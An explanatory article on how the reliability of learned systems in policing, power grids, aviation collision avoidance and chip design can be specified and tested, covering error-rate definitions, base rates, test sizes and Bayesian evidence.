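# Checking the reliability of learned systems in policing, infrastructure and engineering

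## What it means to check a system that learned its task

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written out by an engineer. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the system's outputs fit a collection of examples. The parameters then determine how the system responds to new inputs. Police forces use such systems to search face databases, probation services use them to forecast reoffending, and engineers have built others to propose actions on power grids, keep aircraft apart and design radio chips.

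Checking a learned system means gathering evidence to decide whether to rely on it. This is harder than checking ordinary software for two reasons. The established methods start from written rules, which a learned system lacks. And the *operator*, the person or organisation that uses the system, often wants it because it does the task better than people do, so the operator cannot tell whether an answer is right just by looking at it.

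### Five systems and the people who use them

British police can search about 19 million photographs of people taken into custody. An officer submits an image of an unknown person, often from a security camera or a phone, and a face-recognition algorithm returns possible matches. A government factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), calls this retrospective recognition, as distinct from live recognition. Police ran about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the algorithm. They treat the results as intelligence, not evidence. A trained user and then an investigating officer compare the faces before anyone acts on a match.

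OxRec forecasts whether a suspect or an offender will offend again within two years. The Dutch probation service introduced it in 2018. A probation officer answers a short set of questions, and the software turns the answers into a probability and a category of low, medium or high risk. The officer may depart from the category but must give reasons. The officer's advice then goes to prosecutors and judges.

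A power line that carries too much current overheats. Grid operators can relieve it by changing the connections inside substations so that the current takes other paths. Even a small test grid allows a very large number of such changes. Learned controllers that propose them do well on simulated grids, but *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) states that real use also requires human operators to be able to audit what the controller recommends. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a tool that already recommends switching actions to operators at the Dutch grid company TenneT, though it finds them by optimisation rather than with a learned model.

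ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original system uses a huge table of scores, which researchers have trained neural networks to replace.

The last system is from engineering. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* reported that a team led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton used deep learning to design wireless chips in hours, a task that would take human designers weeks. The layouts look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

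### How a learned system gets its behaviour

The ACAS Xu networks are small enough to follow in detail. Seven quantities describe an encounter between two aircraft: the distance, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system uses a table that scores each of five advisories for 120 million combinations of these quantities, which makes 600 million scores. It looks up the nearest combination and issues the advisory with the highest score. The table takes over two gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained a neural network to approximate it (*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2018).

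A network of this kind multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results, sets negative sums to zero, and repeats this layer by layer until it produces five scores. The parameters start out random, so the first scores are useless. The training procedure compares the network's scores with the table's and computes a loss, a single number that measures the error. It then works out which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves every parameter a little that way, and repeats.

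The version that most researchers use has 45 networks, each with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs. Each network has 13,305 parameters, for a total of about 600,000, or 2.4 megabytes. Within the networks, only these parameters determine when an aircraft turns.

Engineers control the result only indirectly, through the training procedure. When Julian and colleagues used an ordinary squared-error loss, their network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. The best and second-best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a small numerical error swaps them. The team had no rule to correct, so they changed the loss to penalize these swaps more heavily and retrained the network. Agreement rose to 90 to 94 percent.

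### How engineers check conventional safety software

*Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper by Goodloe, describes how civil aviation checks its systems. Engineers list the hazards and the ways each part can fail. They use these, along with the functions the system needs, to write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. A formal specification has two parts, a condition ψ on the state before the program runs and a condition φ on the state afterwards. The program is correct if, whenever it starts with ψ true, it finishes with φ true.

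In an invented example, a requirement states that a horn must sound when an aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer implements this in one line of code, which includes a reference to the requirement. A tester then writes three tests, which check that the horn sounds when the aircraft is low with its gear up, and stays silent when it is high with its gear up or low with its gear down. Together, the tests make each condition both true and false and produce both outcomes. Aviation guidelines require roughly this kind of coverage for the most critical software.

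Engineers can trace requirements to code and code back to requirements. If a requirement has no code behind it, a function is missing. If no test reaches a piece of code, either the tests are incomplete or the code does something nobody asked for, in which case an engineer can find it and delete it.

### Why the tracing breaks

No single parameter among the network's 13,305 implements the requirement that the aircraft turn right when an intruder closes in from the left. Most parameters take part in most answers, so an engineer who altered one to fix a bad advisory would change many other advisories. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that engineers cannot treat a network's code like classical code, and they looked for substitutes that a requirement could trace to. Test coverage is also much less informative for a network. Goodloe observes that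 a tester can easily find inputs that activate every unit but learns little from doing so, because the program has hardly any branches to explore.

The deeper problem is that engineers often turn to learning because they cannot write the requirement down. Goodloe's example is a classifier of bird photographs. Its makers may have gigabytes of examples, but nobody can write a specification of a hummingbird. As Goodloe puts it, "the data is the algorithm". The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on systems whose failure can cause physical harm, likewise says that a learned component has a set of training examples in place of a conventional component's written functional specification.

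Examples are a poor specification because more than one rule fits them. The committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. That rule presumably fitted the photographs its makers had, but it was wrong, and there was no written specification that it contradicted. Safety between the examples depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs.

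ACAS Xu allows a rare test of that assumption because, unlike most learned systems, it has a table that gives the right answer for every point. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the table. The networks matched it in 92 to 99 percent of cases where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of cases where it is a turn. An average over all states would hide this difference. The clear-of-conflict states form large uniform regions, which are easy to approximate, while the turning states lie in narrow regions where a small change in geometry changes the correct advisory. The turn figures are well below the 90 to 94 percent reported by Julian and colleagues, but that result came from a single network with all seven inputs, so the two comparisons do not measure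 the same thing. Boniol and colleagues avoid the problem by compressing the table into a diagram that reproduces every advisory exactly.

The National Academies committee concluded that the problem is partly cultural. Machine-learning researchers mostly try to improve the average performance of single components, while safety engineers start from hazards and specifications and expect failure rates far lower than any learned component achieves alone. The committee does not expect better training to close this gap, so it wants engineers to design whole systems that stay safe even when a learned component is wrong. Its evidence ends in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Its point about specifications still holds, because a more accurate network trained on the same photographs still has no definition of a hummingbird.

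### The terms, with examples

*Verification* means showing that a system meets its specification, and *validation* means showing that the specification captures what the real setting needs. OxRec failed at both, and its failures illustrate the difference between them.

OxRec is a formula in which each answer adds a fitted weight to the score, so its specification is the formula its developers published. Inspectie JenV's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, compared the probation service's software with that formula. The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and vice versa. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. Both errors are failures of verification, and both had been there since 2018. The inspectorate ran the possible combinations of inputs through the calculation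 with and without the defects it had found, and estimated that about 21 percent of forecasts of general reoffending fell into the wrong risk category, mostly too low. None of the software errors came from the learning, and ordinary software checks would have caught them. A learned system needs those checks as much as any other program does.

Even if the software had been correct, it would still have been unclear how well OxRec worked for the people the Dutch service assessed. The developers had fitted the weights to Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, while the Dutch service applied them to suspects and convicted people in the Netherlands and defined eleven of the thirteen variables differently. For instance, it counted voluntary work as having a job. In pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, OxRec gave the reoffender the higher score 75 percent of the time in Sweden and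 68 percent in the Netherlands, compared with 50 percent by chance. Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (2026) that the faulty predictions came from the local implementation, in which the developers had no part, and denied that OxRec relies on old Swedish data. His first point seems fair for the software errors. On the second, Inspectie JenV has the stronger argument, because recalibration lowered everyone's score in the same way but kept the relative weights from the Swedish data.

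The Swedish weights are also a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. The National Academies give the example of a system trained on images from a university hospital and then used at a hospital that treats mostly military veterans. Training keeps the average error low partly by allowing more errors on rare cases, so errors rise when those cases become common.

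The *operating domain* is the declared range of conditions in which people may use the system. A driver-assistance system's domain might be freeways in daylight and good weather. Someone or something then has to detect when fog comes in, and if that is a second learned component, it will also make mistakes.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer that a tester scores an output against. In a trial of face search, it is the identity of the person in the picture, which the tester knows if both photographs come from the same volunteer.

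### When disagreement could mean an error or an improvement

Testers commonly score a new system by comparing it with whatever did the job before, whether a human expert or an older program. This works as long as the older judgement is better than the new system's. But the National Academies find that machine learning now matches or exceeds human performance in many tasks, and the method fails for those tasks. If the system and its operator disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which of them is wrong.

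In ACAS Xu, some of a network's departures from its table were improvements, though a test of agreement with the table would count them all as errors. When Julian and colleagues simulated millions of encounters, their network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one operational measure. They attribute the gain to the network smoothing out some of the table's jumps between grid points. They could detect the improvement only because they had a test independent of both the table and the network, a simulation that showed whether aircraft came too close.

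A probation officer who wants to rate someone as a higher risk than OxRec does has no such simulator to check against. The officer may have noticed something that the formula leaves out. The Dutch version, for example, treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, so it underestimates the risk for people who have one. Or the officer may be reintroducing the kind of bias that the service adopted the tool to prevent. An internal podcast told staff that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin, which is unlikely to encourage them to challenge its ratings.

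### When the truth arrives

What a checker can do about this depends mostly on when the right answer becomes available, if it ever does.

Sometimes a learned system's answer can be checked immediately. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) describes how grid operators already test their own decisions in a simulation tool before acting, and they can test a machine's proposal the same way. If the simulated line loads are below their limits, it matters little how the controller arrived at the proposal. An engineer can likewise build a strange-looking chip and measure its signal. Such a check shows that an answer is good enough, not that it is the best one possible, and it is only as reliable as the simulator or the measurement.

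In other cases *the truth appears later*. For example, the probation service can look up whether a released offender committed another offence within two years, once those two years have passed. An evaluator can then record the forecasts, wait, and compare them with the outcomes. But even the newest people in such a comparison entered it two years ago, and the population may have changed since.

Sometimes nobody can find out whether a system's output was right. If a judge detains someone partly because of a forecast of high risk, nobody will learn what that person would have done if released. If an aircraft turns in response to an advisory and there is no collision, no record shows whether the two aircraft would have collided without the turn. Waiting does not help in these cases, so evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as test cases with known answers or proofs about the system's behaviour.

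Even within one system, some forecasts can be checked and others can't. OxRec's forecasts for people who are released can be compared with what happens later, but for people who stay in prison there is mostly no outcome to compare. A service that scores only the forecasts it can check is therefore testing OxRec on a selected group, and the forecasts may have influenced who was released.

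## Stating how reliable the system must be, and compared with what

OxRec ranks most pairs of people correctly, but the Dutch software put many people in the wrong risk category, so whether OxRec is reliable depends on what "reliable" means. Evidence can settle the question only after someone has written down what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable.

Engineers often make mistakes at this stage. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) cites a small British study of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. The investigators traced 44 percent of the incidents mainly to the specification and only 15 percent to design and implementation.

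### Turning "reliable" into a claim

IEC gives an example requirement for a pressure vessel. To keep the vessel from rupturing, a valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and this should cut the risk by a factor of 150. A failure occurs when the valve does not open in time. The *unit of exposure*, against which testers count failures, is a demand, meaning one occasion when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. The tolerated rate is one failure in 150 demands.

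A tester also needs to know the operating domain, such as the range of temperatures in which the valve must work, and the confidence required. At 95 percent confidence, a valve that fails more often than the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test, and higher confidence requires more trials.

The required reliability is harder to state for live face recognition. Cameras film people in a public place, and an algorithm scores how similar each face is to those on a *watchlist* of people the police are looking for. If a score exceeds the *match threshold*, the system alerts an officer. The *true positive identification rate* (TPIR) is the share of passers-by on the watchlist whom the system correctly identifies. The *false positive identification rate* (FPIR) is the share of passers-by not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

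The failure being counted could be a false alert or the police action that follows it. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the national guidance for officers, distinguishes a false alert, which the operator rejects on screen, from a "confirmed false alert", which is discovered after an officer has stopped the person. The second is much worse for the person, so a force might reasonably set a separate limit for it.

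The unit of exposure also matters, because someone who resembles a wanted person may trigger a false alert every time they pass a camera. The College counts people, while the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) counts passes, so a volunteer who walks by ten times counts ten times. At the laboratory's main threshold, all seven false alerts came from three of the 401 volunteers.

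The denominator of an error rate can mislead readers even more. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live system in 2024–25 were right, and that the false positive rate was 0.0003 percent. The ten false alerts are 0.5 percent of the alerts but 0.0003 percent of the more than three million faces scanned. SW Londoner wrote that the force's "rate of false alerts" fell from 87.5 percent in 2020 to 0.56 percent in 2025, which can only be a share of alerts. Comparing that 0.56 percent with the College's guideline of 0.1 percent, which is a share of people, would wrongly suggest that the force had exceeded the guideline.

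FPIR also depends on the size of the watchlist, because every extra image is another chance of a false match. The laboratory treats FPIR as proportional to watchlist size. At the same threshold, the product it tested has an expected FPIR of 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. Both rates equal about one false match per 100 million comparisons of two faces.

A complete claim might therefore state, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 passes by people not on the watchlist cause an alert. The claim would apply in daylight on a shopping street, with at most 18,000 images on the watchlist and a threshold of 55, and a large enough trial could refute it.

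Forecasts need another definition of failure, because a single outcome can hardly prove a probability wrong. If OxRec gives someone a 30 percent chance of reoffending, either outcome is consistent with the forecast. The reliability claim therefore has to be about groups, such as that about 30 percent of all the people given a 30 percent chance will reoffend. The National Academies call such probabilities well calibrated and want every learned component in a safety-critical system to provide them.

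### The scales in use

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, covers functions that reduce the risk from dangerous equipment, such as emergency shutdowns and railway signals. Engineers first estimate the risk without the function. If a plant would kill someone about once in 10 years, a function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 would reduce that to about once in 800 years. The standard sorts functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) by how much they reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the failure rates for each level, with one set for functions that act only occasionally and another for those that act frequently or continuously.

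| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

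The level belongs to the whole function, from sensor to valve. A neural network on its own does not have one.

Civil aviation bases its reliability requirement on a target accident rate. The US rule for large aircraft, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and never result from a single failure. European guidance defines "extremely improbable" as no more than one in a billion per flight hour, according to Sassofia (2024), a training firm. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that this figure comes from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If 100 different failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, and the allowance is divided equally among them, each is allowed one per billion hours. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year,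 a given failure condition would then occur about once in 330 years.

Regulators do not insist on a failure probability when nobody can work one out. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), exempts some cabin safety equipment from the general probability calculation because evacuations depend on too many factors. The FAA instead asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations. A regulator could treat a learned system the same way if no credible failure rate is available.

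Some engineers think that software has no failure rate. Daniels and Tudor argue that a program does not wear out as a valve does: given the same circumstances, it always fails or always works. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fails on 29 February 2020. IEC 61508 nevertheless allows statistical evidence about software, while DO-178C, the main aviation software guideline, does not let engineers derive a failure rate from the level of rigour to which they developed a program. Defenders of software failure rates reply that troublesome inputs arrive at random times. That seems right for face recognition, where who walks past is a matter of chance. But the rate then depends on the surroundings as well as the system, so it means little without a stated operating domain, and a long run without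 failures is no evidence about conditions that have not yet occurred.

The police figure is based on experience, not on a tolerable number of wrongful stops. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) says that "operational experience to date" suggests an FPIR of 0.1 percent or less in most scenarios. The guidance leaves the acceptable level to the senior responsible officer in each force and warns that aiming for a high TPIR can produce more false alerts than officers can manage. About 35,000 people passed the cameras on Oxford Street in July 2022 during eight hours of filming for the laboratory's dataset. At an FPIR of 0.1 percent, a crowd of that size would produce about 35 false alerts, or one every 14 minutes.

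The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026) announced a statutory code of practice and a regulator that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules, but it set no numerical limit.

### Why a low error rate can still mean mostly wrong alerts

Suppose a million people pass a camera and 100 of them are on the watchlist. If the true positive identification rate (TPIR) is 89 percent, the system correctly flags 89 of those 100. At a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1 in 1,000, it also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900 people, so only 89 of about 1,089 alerts are correct.

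| FPIR | Right alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 89 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 5,700 | 89 | 175 | 34% |
| 1 in 57,000 | 89 | 18 | 84% |

In general, if a fraction *p* of the people who pass are on the watchlist, the share of alerts that are right is

*p* × TPIR / (*p* × TPIR + (1 − *p*) × FPIR).

The fraction *p* is the *base rate*. When it is tiny, even a small FPIR applies to so many people that false alerts far outnumber correct ones. If 1,000 of the million people were on the list instead of 100, 47 percent of alerts would be correct at an FPIR of 1 in 1,000, with no change to the system.

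A force can also start with the share of alerts it wants to be right and calculate the FPIR it needs. If it wants at least half of its alerts to be right with 100 wanted people in a million, it needs an FPIR of about 1 in 11,000. The College's guideline allows an FPIR more than ten times as high.

Two recent London trials had similar false alert rates but very different results. In Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The police counted one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. At London railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras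 at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology. By September the total was over 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the system, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

Both trials were well within the 1 in 1,000 guideline. Perhaps hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations, or perhaps the system missed the people who did. The counts can't show which, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked by. To measure TPIR, police have to put known volunteers or staff on a list and send them past the camera.

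### Choosing a yardstick

An absolute limit, such as one catastrophic failure per billion hours, is the simplest standard. It works when people can agree on how much harm to tolerate, and it does not depend on how well the alternatives perform. However, it can rule out a system that would improve on a bad situation.

Comparing the system with its present operators avoids that problem, but both must be doing the same task. Policing Insight reports that the system police use to search their databases returns the right identity in 99 percent of cases, while people had error rates of up to 32.5 and 34 percent on two standard face-matching tests. In those tests, people judge whether two photographs show the same person. The 99 percent figure is for searching a large database, which no officer could do by eye. Without the software, the police would mostly not search at all, so it is more useful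 to ask whether the extra leads justify the extra mistakes.

Comparing a system with the best available alternative sets a tougher standard. A neural network for ACAS Xu looks attractive compared with the original table, but less so compared with the compressed diagram, which is exact. Sometimes the best alternative is the same product with a stricter threshold.

The last option is to judge the operator and the system together. The College's term "application accuracy" covers both the technology and the human decision that follows. In the example above, if officers reject 90 percent of the 1,000 false alerts and mistakenly reject 5 percent of the 89 right ones, about 100 false alerts and 85 right ones remain. The share that are right rises from 8 to 46 percent. This is the most relevant measure for the person an officer might stop, but it requires testing the officers too, and the National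 Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithm. If officers approve nearly everything the system flags, the joint result will be little better than the system's own.

### What "better than the average operator" can hide

A system that makes fewer errors can still do more harm if its errors are more serious. Suppose grid operators choose a poor switching action 10 times in 1,000, at a cost of €1,000 each time, while a learned controller does so only twice in 1,000. If one in ten of the controller's errors causes a blackout that costs €100,000 and the rest cost €1,000 each, its errors cost an average of €21,800 per 1,000 decisions, more than twice the operators' €10,000.

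The National Academies want designers to divide the operating domain into scenarios and set a target error rate for each, with much lower rates where a mistake would do more harm. Developers can then penalize the more harmful errors more heavily in training. Separate targets are better than a single average error rate, but they only cover scenarios that someone thought to list.

Copies of a system also share their errors. If 1,000 operators each have an independent 1 percent chance of misjudging a situation, about ten will get it wrong. If 1,000 copies of one system face the same situation, they will all get it right or all get it wrong. The average error rate can be the same in both cases, but only the copies can fail everywhere at once. OxRec's swapped formulas, for example, were in the software that the whole Dutch service used.

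Shared errors also weaken backups. Two independent controllers that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million, while two identical ones can fail together once in 1,000. Writing the second program separately helps less than one would expect. Daniels and Tudor describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict. But a later analysis of the same data found that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times as reliable as one version.

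Finally, a system with an acceptable average error rate can still have a high error rate for one group. At a threshold of 50 with 18,000 images, the product that the National Physical Laboratory tested has an expected FPIR of 1 in 1,900 overall, well within the College's guideline, but the estimate for Black women is about 1 in 375, well outside it. That estimate has a wide margin of error, but the laboratory found the variation between groups statistically significant and judged the system not equitable at this setting. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's own deployments involved Black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to establish a bias or rule one out.

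### Is better on average good enough?

The case for accepting such a system is that human operators already make mistakes that hurt people. If operators cause 100 injuries a year and a learned system would cause 60, each year spent waiting for a perfect system results in 40 avoidable injuries. An absolute limit may hold the machine to a standard that the people it replaces have never met. Shared errors also have an advantage, since one correction can reach every copy, whereas each new operator has to learn from scratch.

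One objection is that some of the 60 people harmed might have been safe under the old arrangement. If they mostly belong to one group, the system has shifted harm onto that group as well as reducing the total. This is a reason to set limits on harm for each group as well as for the total, but not to reject every improvement, since any change in safety policy creates some new victims.

The average may also be unreliable. A system that does better on average in testing can do worse in use because of distribution shift, and the test may not include rare disasters. The argument from averages is therefore strongest where errors are frequent, similar in severity and independent of one another. It is weakest for systems like power grids, where one shared error could outweigh years of small gains. There, a better average should count only if the system also meets an absolute limit on its worst failures.

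A lower error rate can lead to more errors if people use the system more as a result. A force that halves its FPIR and scans three times as many people will wrongly flag 50 percent more people. The Home Office is already paying to triple the number of live face recognition vans in England and Wales, so a limit on the rate alone would not cap the number of people the police wrongly stop.

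## Testing: how many trials support how strong a claim

IEC's pressure valve may fail at most once in 150 demands on average. If engineers raise the pressure 150 times and the valve opens every time, they still can't be confident that it meets this requirement, because a valve that fails once in 100 demands, which is too often, would pass the same test 22 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident, they need 448 openings in a row.

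### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails on one trial. If the trials are *independent*, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in the next, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees a clean run can reject every value of *p* that would have produced it less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives is the 95 percent upper limit:

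(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure rate to show | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 150 | 448 | 689 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
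| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years.

A failure during the test does not have to end it. The 3 in 3/*n* becomes 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two, so a tester who sees one failure needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But the tester has to set the plan beforehand, because someone who keeps extending a test until the figures look acceptable will pass more than 5 percent of bad systems.

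Good systems often fail these tests too. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 demands, a system that fails on average once in 20,000 has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 100,000 has a 74 percent chance. A developer who wants to pass therefore needs either a system much better than the limit or a longer test that allows some failures.

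Rejecting a bad system takes far less work than confirming that a good one is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

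### Why tests cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, or an average of one failure per ten billion hours. One copy of the system would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. Even then the testers would have seen only one failure, which is too few for a confident estimate.

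Fixing each fault as it is found would still take too long to reach the target, according to Butler and Finelli's extrapolations from data on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

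Testing and fixing bring diminishing returns because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a command and control system whose testers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures gives confidence that it did not. This problem is worse for a neural network because no repair affects only the faulty behaviour.

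Systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, if a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to about 16 months. A controller that proposes a few switching actions a day might qualify. Testers would need millions of realistic situations and an automatic way to check each answer.

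Some later writers credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two deny this and say the limit depends on the system and on what evidence can be collected about it. A protection system with a few lines of code is very different from air traffic control. Their 1993 paper does cite British nuclear guidance that allowed nobody to assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection must get some of it from separate safety mechanisms.

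### Why several versions do not solve the problem

Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority, so it fails only when at least two versions fail together. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, each pair of versions fails together once in a trillion runs. There are three pairs, so the system fails about three times in a trillion runs, or about once in 93 million hours at one run per second. Testers could show a one-in-a-million rate for each version in about 35 days, so assuming independence appears to let them support a claim about thousands of years of operation.

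If the versions don't fail independently, the same figures are compatible with any failure rate from zero to about one every 93 hours. To find the actual rate, testers would have to measure how often two versions fail together. These joint failures must be as rare as the failures allowed for the whole system, so measuring them would take as long as testing the whole system.

Even a very long test can lead engineers to underestimate how often a system fails. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

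Littlewood and Strigini explain that versions can fail together, even when their makers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each version fails on a random tenth of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in a million, but they do so on 1 in 10,000. Two networks trained on the same photographs probably have even more in common, including any gaps in the photographs.

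### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and *Bayesian inference* combines that knowledge with the results. The tester first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities form the *prior*. The tester then multiplies each probability by the chance that its failure rate would have produced the test results, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

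Littlewood and Strigini start with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is exactly one half. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, an assessor therefore needs a billion failure-free hours of testing. For very low failure rates, this prior requires about as much testing as the rule of three.

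A stronger prior can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a system fails once in 100,000 demands on average and a 10 percent chance that it fails once in 1,000. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the probability of the lower rate rises to 99.4 percent. Without the prior, the rule of three requires 300,000 failure-free trials for 95 percent confidence in that rate.

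But the saving depends on the worse rate the assessor chose as the alternative. If that rate had been 1 in 10,000, the same trials would have raised the assessor's confidence only from 90 to 92 percent. Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. An assessor wants at least an even chance that a system will run for a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. In one solution, the assessor must believe before the test that the chance is 46 percent.

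*Conservative Bayesian inference* was developed to reduce the scope for convenient priors. The assessor states only the part of the prior that they can defend, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε. The calculation then assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. To support a weaker limit *b* on the failure rate, it puts the probability θ at ε and all the rest just above *b*, where a clean run does least to rule it out. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the rate is at most *b* is at least

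θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

If the assessor is already 90 percent sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, reaching 95 percent confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 8,300 clean trials instead of 30,000. If the assessor is only 50 percent sure, it takes about 33,000, so the prior belief doesn't reduce the testing needed. If the claim to be supported is that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, the guaranteed confidence stays at 90 percent however long the test runs, because the remaining 10 percent of the prior probability could lie just above that rate.

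The source of the 90 percent therefore matters a lot. One possible source is the development method's track record. If all *n* of a team's earlier products met their requirements, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92 percent. This assumes that the new product resembles the old ones and that the old ones were shown to have succeeded. For very low failure rates, showing that they succeeded raises the original problem again.

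In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini added that good engineering practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has a particular failure rate. That may help with a short conventional program, but it helps little with a network like those for ACAS Xu, which disagreed with their own table on at least 30 percent of turns.

### Simulating rare failures

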